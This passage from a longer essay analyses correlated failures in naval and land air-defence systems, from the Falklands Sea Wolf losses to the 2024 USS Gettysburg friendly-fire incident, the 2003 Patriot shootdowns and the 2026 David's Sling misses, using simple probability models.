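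Accounts of this moment differ less than they seem to. MercoPress reported that a computer "froze", which is probably how it looked to the crew, since the launcher swung back to its stowed position. An older *25th May 1982* page on the HMS Coventry website states that Broadsword could see two targets before it locked on to one. In Burke's version, the radar picked up both pairs of jets, so the two targets may have been the two pairs. Canning's explanation deserves the most weight because he wrote it within a month and named the part of the system that lost the track.

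### The turn across the line of fire

The second pair of aircraft arrived within a minute of the bomb hitting Broadsword at 18:18. This time Sea Wolf's forward tracker locked on to one of them and held it. Seconds before Sea Wolf was due to fire, the missile controller reported that Coventry had turned to starboard ahead of Broadsword and was crossing the line of fire. Canning watched on a television monitor as Coventry fired its last Sea Dart. Its hull then blocked the view, and the lock broke.

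Sea Wolf could not fire past the obstruction because the missile had no radar of its own. Broadsword steered it by measuring the angle between missile and target until impact, so the ship needed an unbroken view of the jet.

That last Sea Dart had no real target either. Burke concludes that the 909 radar had locked on briefly, almost certainly to an echo from Pebble Island, and that the crew fired mainly to frighten the pilots. The missile landed in a peat bog on the island. Meanwhile, Coventry's turn had put the jets on its port side. On that side, a faulty sight gave the main gun the wrong elevation, so it fired into the sea, and a smaller cannon jammed. Three bombs hit the ship.

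### Software or seamanship

MercoPress, reporting on a documentary made with both captains, blamed the loss on both missile failures and ships getting in each other's way. Arguably, position and manoeuvre alone decided the outcome. The Navy put Coventry and Broadsword too close to land for Sea Dart, and Coventry then blocked Broadsword's Sea Wolf, which was working. The software fault let a bomb hit Broadsword, but that ship survived without casualties.

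This reading is largely right about the sinking itself. Even if the computer had handled the first pair perfectly, the second pair would still have come, and Coventry's turn would still have blocked the frigate's view. If Coventry had kept clear, Sea Wolf would have had a good chance of at least one hit, but that was hardly certain, because the system had lost its previous target about a minute earlier.

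But the turn was partly a response to the failure of the missiles. According to Burke, Coventry's captain first ordered a turn to port, to go back along the patrol line, then changed it to starboard to keep the approaching aircraft on that side. The older page describes the turn as a last-minute evasive manoeuvre. On either account, the crew was improvising because Sea Dart could not defend the ship. The pairing of the two ships had also been improvised, only a few weeks earlier. Engineers had tested each missile system for years, but the two crews had little chance to practise moving together while both were under attack.

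Because the crews trusted their missiles, the ships also held off two nearby British Sea Harrier fighters. According to Canning's report, Coventry did this before the first attack, when the pilots could see the Skyhawks and were three miles from intercepting them. Burke writes that the fighters were too far away at that point, and that both ships declined their help against the second pair, when the fighters were seconds from a shot. According to the older page, Broadsword called them off from the first pair. Each ship's side therefore has a version in which the other ship made the first decision. All three versions agree that the crews expected a missile system to deal with the raid, and a fighter close to the target might have been hit by British missiles.

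### What the two failures had in common

Sea Dart lost the jets among echoes from land, and Sea Wolf lost them when one contact became two. A designer could reasonably have expected these faults in separate equipment to occur independently. The jets' low approach from behind an island made them coincide, because it hid the jets from Sea Dart's radar and left too little time to recover a lost Sea Wolf track. At 480 knots, a jet covers 6.5 nautical miles in 49 seconds. With more time, the crew might have pointed Sea Wolf at one of the two aircraft again.

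Sea Wolf's tracking radar also had difficulty with low targets because it received reflections of them from the sea surface. Edwards noted that this problem was worse in calm water, and the sea was calm on 25 May. Canning did not blame reflections for the lost track, so they may have played no part, but the conditions that disabled the outer layer of defence were also unfavourable for Sea Wolf, the inner layer.

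Inspecting the two systems would not have revealed this common cause, because it was the attacker's approach rather than a broken part that both systems shared. The attacker had chosen that approach because of its effect on one of them. Different designs give some protection against shared faults, as discussed later using 27 versions of one interceptor program, but they do not make failures independent when the same approach is difficult for both systems.

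### What the trials had covered

Sea Wolf had an impressive record from extensive trials at Woomera in Australia, at Aberporth in Wales and aboard the frigate HMS Penelope. In the best-known test, another ship about 20 kilometres away fired a 4.5-inch shell towards the defended ship, whose crew did not know when it was coming. Sea Wolf detected the shell and destroyed it in flight, according to a company history quoted in Marconi Radar History's *Sea Wolf (GWS 25) (GWS 26)*. The makers liked to repeat the demonstration for possible customers, and tracking shells became a standard performance test.

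A test with one shell cannot show what the computer does when a contact splits, even though a shell is much smaller than a Skyhawk and so seems harder to hit. The test reflected the threat the designers had in mind, mainly large Soviet anti-ship missiles. Attack pilots commonly fly in pairs, so the input that defeated Sea Wolf was ordinary and easy to arrange.

Simulation may not have filled the gap. Bernard de Neumann, whose team of mathematicians modelled the system for its makers, recalled in Marconi Radar History that the modelling was meant to reduce the number of trials. He described the model as including the ship and an "attacking threat", in the singular. His wording is weak evidence of what the team ran, but if they simulated only one attacker, the simulation, like the test against the shell, could not have shown how the system handled several targets at once.

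None of these short accounts mentions a trial with two aircraft in close formation, though an unpublished trial may have tested this. Burke calls the merging of close aircraft a "known issue" with Broadsword's radar, but does not say who knew of it or since when. If engineers knew before the war, the mistake was to leave the fault uncorrected, as with the Patriot's clock. If crews discovered it in the Falklands, testing had missed it.

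### HMS Brilliant and the later changes

A possible warning came on 12 May, when the frigate HMS Brilliant and the destroyer HMS Glasgow were working as a similar pair. Four Skyhawks attacked first. Brilliant's Sea Wolf shot down two, and a third crashed while trying to avoid a missile. Sea Wolf then failed during an attack by a second group, and a bomb damaged Glasgow. It is unclear whether this was the same fault that appeared on Broadsword. The success against the first group shows that the system could sometimes handle several aircraft at once, which is consistent with a fault that depends on how close together they fly.

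The correction is also hard to trace. De Neumann recalled that his team simulated proposed "tweaks" to Sea Wolf during the campaign, often in the middle of the night, but not what the tweaks were. Edwards described a thermal camera, new radars and better signal processing, but no change to how the computer handled a contact that split. Some of these improvements did not come from the war. The Navy chose the new tracker early in 1982, and the contract for it started in March, two months before Coventry sank.

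The war persuaded the Navy to give its later destroyers their own short-range defence. It first planned a lighter version of Sea Wolf, which was later cancelled. According to *Postwar* on the HMS Coventry website, the ships instead received Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-firing gun. A destroyer with its own short-range defence depends less on a frigate having a clear view past it.

Newer frigates launched Sea Wolf vertically, which removed the delay of reloading launchers by hand during a long attack. The missile still needed a tracker with a clear view of the target, so a ship in the way would still have blocked it. In 1986 Edwards wrote that each tracker could still handle only one target at a time, and that the system might still be limited against several closely spaced threats. He described a proposed version with radars that could follow several targets at once. The programme ended in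 1987.

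## The friendly fire from USS Gettysburg in 2024

At about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier that the cruiser was there to protect. One missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and the other missed by about 100 feet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. This failure differed from those at Dhahran and off the Falklands, where the defences failed to hit the enemy, because Gettysburg's radar and missiles worked well enough to hit a fast jet.

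The Houthis were attacking that night. The strike group (the carrier and its escorts) shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The ship's identification equipment malfunctioned, and the people using it didn't know. Neither saturation nor exhaustion explains the shootdown of the Super Hornet, because four targets are a small load for a system designed to handle mass raids.

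### How an Aegis cruiser tells friend from enemy

Aegis, the US Navy's automated combat system, connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar tracks an object, but other sources have to show whose side it is on. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained how the radar and these sources fit together in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay he wrote before the Navy published its investigation. The table combines his account with the investigators' findings, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times reported in most detail.

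| Source | What it supplies | Its state that night |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1, the ship's main radar | Position and movement | Coverage reduced until shortly before the launches |
| IFF | A coded reply from friendly aircraft | Failing intermittently for weeks |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Down for three hours that evening; identity reports faulty |
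| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Radar measurements pooled between ships and aircraft | Down, according to Eyer |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A view from above | Radar trouble |
| Electronic sensors | The type of radar an aircraft is using | Identified the jet, according to Eyer, but the report got stuck in the computer |

Aegis's Command and Decision component merges these inputs into one picture. When an IFF reply arrives, the software compares positions and times to match it to a radar track. A jet flying at 250 knots covers about 1.3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a reply that reaches the software ten seconds late gives a position the jet has already left. The software may then attach the reply to the wrong track or to none. Sailors on Gettysburg had reported such symptoms, including out-of-date IFF displays and replies that did not match the pooled radar data.

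A friendly IFF reply outweighs all other evidence of an aircraft's identity. Eyer writes that the ship automatically sends a final IFF query before any missile launch and that the system blocks the launch if the reply is friendly. But this safeguard relies on the same IFF equipment as the original identification, so one fault can disable both.

A missing reply is harder to interpret. Under the alert in force that night, Eyer writes, ships were supposed to shoot down anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Whether that is sensible depends on how well IFF is working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly jets and 2 enemy missiles are in the air, and that 2% of the jets fail to reply. The chance that a silent contact is a friend is then

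$$\frac{20 \times 0.02}{20 \times 0.02 + 2} = \frac{0.4}{2.4} \approx 17\%.$$

If IFF fails for half of the jets, the chance is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.5}{20 \times 0.5 + 2} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 83\%.$$

A contact that sends no IFF reply looks the same on the screen whether IFF is working or failing. Only a crew that knows IFF is failing can tell that the contact is probably one of its own jets.

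### From the air strike to the two launches

Gettysburg directed the strike group's air defence but took no part in planning the air strikes that the Truman launched against the Houthis on the evening of 21 December. The crew on watch did not understand the timing of the operation or how the jets were supposed to return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

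About an hour after the strikes began, Link 16 went down for three hours. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. When the jets headed home, some messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Under that belief, the number of friendly jets in the calculation above is zero, so any silent contact must be a missile.

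A new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that these sailors did not know about the IFF malfunction. Around the same time, Gettysburg's own helicopter was landing, and the crew had to reduce the radar's coverage to avoid harming the aircraft.

According to Eyer, one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship lost track of it. When the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it an incoming missile. If he is right, the ship lost a correct identification along with the track. Eyer relied on unnamed informants, and the published findings confirm only that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

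Air Force Times, citing the investigation, puts both launches between 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. local time, although other accounts range from shortly before two to around three. The crew of the first jet, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile. They accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

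The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice the mistake, because a supposed missile appeared as a blue track, the colour for friendly units. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's battle watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, though he had only about a minute after the first launch to do so.

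### How much of the coincidence was bad luck

Apart from the radar trouble on the E-2D and the IFF fault, most of the problems that night came from the same source, the pressure of operations. The radar trouble was the least connected to the rest, since it arose in a separate aircraft. The IFF fault existed before that night's fighting.

The crew's unfamiliarity with the strike group is the clearest example. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and it rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea days before the shootdown. The group had planned ten days of joint training at sea before the deployment but got two, because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One official on the group's staff told investigators that they had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

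The same pressure probably explains why known faults were not fixed. Business Insider reported that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. Yet the strike group did little to address the IFF failures, and crew members did not properly report them up the chain of command. Investigators also thought fatigue may have contributed. Gettysburg had operated for weeks with a poor IFF system without hitting a friendly aircraft, which may have made the fault seem tolerable, much as the absence of earlier tracking problems reassured the Patriot's technicians.

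The helicopter landing and the change of watch are less clear cases. Both are routine, and the watch changes at set times. But they overlapped with the return of the jets, when the ship most needed full radar coverage and a crew that knew what was in the air. Commanders could have foreseen the overlap, even if nobody intended it.

A small model shows how much a common source matters. Take four conditions, each present on 10% of nights. If they are independent, all four coincide on 0.1⁴ of nights, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that one night in 20 is a hard one, on which each condition has a 60% chance of occurring. To keep the overall rate at 10%, the chance on an ordinary night must be about 7.4%. All four then coincide with probability

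$$0.05 \times 0.6^4 + 0.95 \times 0.074^4 \approx 0.0065,$$

or about one night in 154. That is 65 times as often, although each condition is exactly as common as before. An inspector who measured the four rates one at a time would find 10% for each and could not tell the two situations apart.

These numbers are invented, but the Navy's conclusions suggest that nobody had looked at the conditions together. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

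### A software fault across the fleet

When the Navy published its findings on 4 December 2025, an officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers. TWZ quoted him as saying it was "across the board". Sustained combat operations involving more than 30 surface warships had revealed a number of Aegis software problems. Since the shootdown, the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including some unrelated to IFF, and the work was still under way.

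Ships with this software had gone through tests and exercises before they deployed, but these can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a fault has a 5% chance of appearing in each hour, independently of the others, a four-hour test has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of missing it. A fleet in combat for months runs the same software for many thousands of hours, with real aircraft coming and going and several data networks in use at once. The joint training that the Navy cut from ten days to two would have come closer to those conditions than a test of IFF alone, but I doubt that eight more days would have been enough, since the problem had gone uncorrected on ships across the fleet.

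Eyer gives a different explanation. He claims the Command and Decision software was rushed to the ship with faults that its suppliers knew about but did not disclose to the crew. He says three kinds of message could get stuck in it: IFF replies, the identity reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the electronic sensors. A fault in the software that merges these messages would be a common cause of failure for all three, even though they look like separate checks on an aircraft's identity.

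The official findings support part of this account, because investigators listed problems with IFF and with the Link 16 identity reports. They do not confirm that anyone knew of the faults before delivery. If engineers did know, testing had found the faults and the mistake was to ship the software without a warning; otherwise, the faults came to light only in combat.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. "Forceful backup" means that sailors speak up firmly when they think a decision is wrong. The summary does not mention IFF or software. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures had contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions that its own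 article describes.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They argued that he could have understood and reduced the effects of the faulty systems and the crew's poor proficiency, and that several pieces of information available to him pointed to friendly aircraft. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate view of the situation.

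Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ reported that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reported that his standard two-year tour had ended. The accounts may not conflict, because the Navy uses "relieved" for both dismissals and ordinary changes of command.

Eyer argues that the Navy tends to blame one captain to avoid questions about the wider system. That is a fair objection to the summary, but a weaker one to the investigation itself, which criticised people at several levels and recorded the equipment faults. Working IFF would very probably have prevented the launches. So would a crew that knew IFF was failing and checked by voice whether any jets were still in the air. The second point is the more important one for judging Hodges, but replacing him did not fix the same software on other ships.

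### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The US military had seen similar failures 21 years earlier. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. As it began to descend, its path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the Tornado by IFF and received no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was heading for them, and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the American finding that they had followed their procedures and were not negligent.

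The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs was broken.

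The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may also be why it lacked the codes. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed.

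On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated it as one too. A second battery then made the same mistake. According to the official findings reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile.

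Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Both used the same kind of radar and software, and if a weakness in either misled both crews, the second report added almost no evidence. The published findings do not explain why the operators made the error, so a shared weakness in the software is only a plausible explanation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both cases. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already shown this. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Unlike the Gettysburg fault, this one had appeared in exercises, and the military went to war without correcting it.

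The board also found that the Patriot's operating rules did not suit the war. They were largely automatic, which makes sense when many missiles are coming and there is no time to think. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, all with success or probable success, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the Patriots, with about 60 batteries, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one wrongful engagement per million observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average. The danger depended on the number of friendly aircraft, so a test against missiles alone would have missed it.

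The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is weak evidence about automated ground defences because accounts differ on what shot them down. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Congressional data listed the jets as friendly-fire losses in September, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), but investigators do not appear to have published a final report.

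### Why a human decision was not enough

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot because the army had trained them to trust the software. The British inquiry similarly found that crews learned to react quickly and engage early. An operator who questions the computer's label for a target can stop a mistaken launch.

The Gettysburg incident shows that asking a human to approve a launch adds little protection if the human knows only what is on the screen. People made the decision to fire, but they relied on a picture assembled by software. Investigators found that crew members relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. The crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The same problem arises when AI identifies targets.

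Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. He also writes that the operator who recognised the jet from its radar emissions reported this by pressing a button, which sent the report into the faulty computer system. Telling the captain directly would have bypassed the software.

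Operators also need to know when a source has stopped working. After the loss of the Tornado, the commander of the RAF's combat forces recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Tornado's crew had no such warning, and 21 years later the new watch on Gettysburg did not know that the ship's own IFF was failing.

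## The missed interceptions at Dimona and Arad in 2026

On the evening of 21 March 2026, two Iranian ballistic missiles hit Dimona and Arad, neighbouring towns in southern Israel, after Israeli crews tried and failed to intercept them. Nobody died. Kershner reported about 175 wounded in *Israel's missile defence system under scrutiny after Iranian attack*, a New York Times report, while Yttach (2026) reported nearly 200 in *IDF investigation finds Dimona and Arad missile strikes unrelated*.

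David's Sling missed both times, less than six weeks after passing a series of tests. The air force said the two misses were unrelated, but it has not published their causes. Outsiders have little more than a count of hits and misses, whereas auditors investigating the Patriot failure at Dhahran could check the suspected error against the system's code.

### A medium-range system against long-range missiles

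Israel defends itself against missiles in layers. Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and Arrow 2 does so lower down, with help from American Thaad batteries. Iron Dome handles short-range rockets. David's Sling, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is the middle layer. Its original targets were heavy rockets and cruise missiles, according to AFP's *Israel's David's Sling system failed to intercept Iranian missiles* (2026), though the defence publisher Janes lists short-range ballistic missiles instead. Designers expected these threats to come from 40 to 300 kilometres away, but Iran's missiles come from about 1,500 kilometres away.

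The extra distance matters because a ballistic missile must fly faster to go further. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, the speed needed for a range *R* is

$$v = \sqrt{gR},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives about 1.7 kilometres per second for 300 kilometres and 3.8 for 1,500. The missile comes down at roughly the speed at which it went up, until the air slows it. With five times the range, it therefore arrives about 2.2 times as fast, and the defence has less than half the time for each step of the engagement.

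Fabian's *Israel said to upgrade David's Sling system* reports that David's Sling first faced Iranian missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025 and shot down several. Developers modified the system during the war. They then conducted live firings against simulated future threats, which Israel National News' *David's Sling completes live-fire testing* describes, and later ran the tests that the government announced on 11 February 2026.

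Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence development, said that second series ended in "complete success" in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *David's Sling Weapon System Successfully Completes Complex Test Series* (2026). The announcement came 17 days before war with Iran began. It mentions existing and emerging threats but doesn't give the number of firings or the target speeds, so it is hard to know how much the success proves. A system that misses one target in five still has an 11% chance of hitting ten out of ten (0.8¹⁰).

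### Saving the Arrow interceptors

The success of June 2025 was one reason to use David's Sling against Iranian missiles, and the shortage of Arrow interceptors was another. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Israel had fired 122 of its 150 Arrows by 24 March, according to Drop Site News' *Israeli Missile Interceptors Have Dwindled to "Double Digits"*. A week before the misses, American officials had described Israel as critically low on interceptors (Talcott, 2026, *Israel is running critically low on interceptors, US officials say*).

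The Israeli military denied this. But senior officers told the newspaper Haaretz that the length of the war had forced them to weigh the risk of hits against the need to preserve interceptors, and that they had used David's Sling for this reason, according to an Arabic report by the news site Arab48 (2026). The two statements can both be true, because a military can avoid running out of its best interceptors by rationing them early enough.

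Officials told Calcalist, in *Why David's Sling missed*, that availability mattered more than price, although an Arrow 3 costs two to three times as much as a David's Sling interceptor. More money could not have solved the problem in March, because crews fire interceptors ordered two or three years earlier, as a security official explained in Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*.

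Accounts differ on whether people or computers choose the interceptor for each missile. According to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026), the choice is largely automated, under an air force policy that takes account of stocks and available batteries. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that commanders decide in real time, and Ben Kimon (2026), in Ynet's Hebrew edition, also wrote that the systems are not automatic. Either way, the choice follows a policy set beforehand, and a policy of saving Arrows sends more long-range missiles to David's Sling.

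The policy also removed a layer of Israel's defence. David's Sling normally engages a missile after Arrow has missed it. If commanders hold Arrow back, David's Sling is the only system that tries to intercept the missile. Israeli media reported that Arrow 3 was not used on 21 March, according to Kershner. A miss at low altitude leaves little time for another attempt, because a warhead at Mach 5 covers its last 15 kilometres in about nine seconds.

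Israel still had interceptors, whereas batteries in Ukraine had probably run out. But because Israel feared running out, it used David's Sling against targets that the system would otherwise have met less often, which changed the system's operational profile.

### What happened on the night

On 23 March the military confirmed to AFP that David's Sling had malfunctioned. Early reports had named the wrong systems. The Jerusalem Post reported that Thaad had missed the missile over Arad, while Ynet's *Heavy warhead missiles slam into Dimona and Arad after interceptors failure* blamed Arrow and described footage of a last attempt by Iron Dome. It is still unclear how many interceptors the crews fired at each missile and whether another layer of defence was also used. The interval between the strikes is uncertain too. The Jerusalem Post put it at less than an hour and Kershner at about three hours.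 Kershner's figure is probably more reliable because she wrote later.

The air force's preliminary investigation, finished by the next morning, found that both missiles were Qadrs, a known Iranian type, and that the same system had intercepted two other Qadrs that night, according to Israel National News. In remarks published by the religious site Hidabroot (2026), Brigadier General Gilad Keinan, the air force's chief of staff, mentioned two "previous" interceptions near Dimona but gave no date. The count of two misses in four attempts on one night therefore rests mainly on the Israel National News report.

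Officials gave different explanations for the misses. The military called them a statistical event, Keinan spoke of "a chain of glitches", and unnamed officials in Ynet's *Security sources* blamed an integration of systems that had not succeeded this time. A statistical miss can happen when everything works, because no interceptor hits every time, but a malfunction has a particular cause that will produce more misses whenever its conditions return. All the officials insisted that there was no "systemic failure", but none defined the term, which could reasonably include a faulty connection between two systems.

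### The chance of two misses in four attempts

The military reported that it had intercepted 92% of the roughly 440 ballistic missiles fired since the war began. Suppose that every engagement fails with probability 8% and that failures are independent. The chance of two or more misses in four attempts is then

$$1 - 0.92^4 - 4 \times 0.08 \times 0.92^3 \approx 0.0344,$$

or about 3.4%. That looks suspicious for one night, but 21 March was the war's 22nd day. If each night had four such engagements, the chance of at least one night with two or more misses was

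$$1 - (1 - 0.0344)^{22} \approx 0.54.$$

Such a night was therefore slightly more likely than not, even if the misses were unconnected. On these assumptions, the air force's statement is plausible.

The 8% is the weakest assumption. It covers several types of missile and every defence system, including Arrow, Thaad and David's Sling. It also can't refer to missiles like those that hit Dimona and Arad, because 8% of 440 is about 35 missiles and a military spokesman counted only four direct hits in the whole war up to then.

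Haaretz's weekly figures, as Arab48 reported them, suggest where the others went:

| Period | Missiles fired | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | about 220 | 5% |
| Week 2 | about 100 | 7% |
| Week 3 | 80 to 100 | 16% |
| Week 4 | 80 to 100 | 23% |
| Week 5 | about 90 | 10% |
| Last five days | about 60 | 27% |

In the first three weeks about 32 of 410 missiles got through, again 8%, so the military and Haaretz were probably counting the same thing. Over the whole war 77 got through, and 61 of these had cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs at a height of 7 or 8 kilometres. The missiles at Dimona and Arad had single warheads, so most of the 8% were a different kind of failure.

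The result of the calculation depends heavily on which rate goes into it:

| Assumed miss rate | Where it comes from | Two or more misses in four | At least one such night in 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Four direct hits in about 400 missiles | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| 8% | The military's overall figure | 3.4% | 54% |
| 20% | Invented, for a system in an unfamiliar role | 18% | 99% |

Chance could explain the misses on 21 March if David's Sling often misses Qadr missiles, but Israel has not published its miss rate against them. Chance would be a poor explanation if that rate were 1%, but at 20%, at least one such night would be expected during the war.

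The rate also changed during the war. With Haaretz's figure for each week instead of a constant 8%, the chance of at least one such night rises from 54% to about 77%, and the chance for 21 March is 23%. The rate rose partly because of Iran's choice of weapons. Only 3 of the 35 missiles that got through in June 2025 had cluster warheads. When an attacker learns, misses bunch together in time, even if no fault links one engagement to the next.

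These four engagements are also a biased sample, because people picked them out after two had failed. Iran was firing 10 to 15 missiles a day at the time. With 12 engagements a day and an 8% miss rate, two or more misses would occur on about a quarter of days.

### What "no connection" can mean

Four results would be weak evidence of a shared weakness even if the miss rate were known. If a shared weakness made David's Sling miss half its targets that night, the probability of exactly two misses in four would be 37.5%. If the misses were independent, the probability would be about 3.3% at a miss rate of 8% and 15% at a miss rate of 20%. The shared weakness therefore makes the result about 12 times as likely as the 8% rate does, but only 2.4 times as likely as the 20% rate does. Neither ratio is enough to conclude that there was a shared weakness without some idea of how common such weaknesses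 are.

The two successful interceptions rule out a fault that defeats every shot at a Qadr, such as a dead radar, but there could still have been a latent fault that appears only under particular conditions, such as a certain angle of approach or a certain way the missile breaks up as it falls. Although the four missiles were of one type, they may have differed in these ways. Off the Falklands, HMS Brilliant's Sea Wolf shot down two jets and then failed against the next group.

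The air force had better evidence than these counts because it could examine the records of each engagement. If it found a different error in each, that is a good reason to reject a single broken part as the cause. But it first denied a connection within a day of the strikes, and Israel National News reported on 23 March that the military was still investigating the technical causes. The air force also had reasons to reassure the public and to avoid telling Iran anything useful.

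The same condition can turn different errors into failures. A faster target leaves less time and less room for error at every step, so two separate glitches that would be harmless against a slow rocket might each be enough to let a Qadr through. Coventry and Broadsword had faults in separate equipment, and one low approach from behind an island made both matter. The wider role of David's Sling could have had the same effect. The military's description in Fabian's article, "separate and unrelated errors", would then be accurate, but the misses would still be correlated.

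### Why more interceptors stop helping

Defenders usually compensate for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each target. If each interceptor misses 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, four independent shots would all miss only 0.16% of the time.

Now suppose that 2% of engagements carry a fault that defeats every shot, such as a wrong position from the radar. In the other 98% the shots behave as before. With *k* shots, leakage is

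$$L(k) = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.2^k.$$

| Shots | Leakage, independent misses | Leakage, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 2.0% |

The common-cause fault keeps leakage at 2% or more, however many shots are fired. It is hard to detect with a single shot, where it raises leakage only from 20% to 21.6%. Even testers who knew that the rate without the fault was exactly 20% would need around 2,500 single firings to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. With four shots, however, leakage is more than 13 times what it would be if shots failed independently.

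The floor also affects how fast a defence uses up its interceptors. Firing four interceptors instead of three at each of 1,000 missiles uses another 1,000 interceptors and stops about six more missiles. A commander who believed that misses were independent would expect the fourth shot to stop a similar number, but would also expect almost no missiles to get through after it.

Using two different systems works better than firing more shots from one. If each system has its own 2% fault and the two faults are independent, two shots from each leave

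$$0.059 \times 0.059 \approx 0.35\%,$$

compared with 2.2% for four shots from one system. Israel gave up some of this advantage when it saved Arrows and relied on David's Sling alone, however many interceptors David's Sling had.

The benefit shrinks if the systems share a weakness. In May 2025 both Arrow 3 and Thaad missed a Houthi missile that landed near Ben Gurion Airport. The military blamed a technical problem in an interceptor, according to Ynet's *Houthi missile hit near Ben Gurion Airport due to 'technical issue'*. A defect in one interceptor cannot explain why the other system also missed. The second miss may have been bad luck, or the missile may have been difficult for both systems. Separately written software can similarly share errors, which an experiment measured using 27 versions of one program.

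### The beta-factor model

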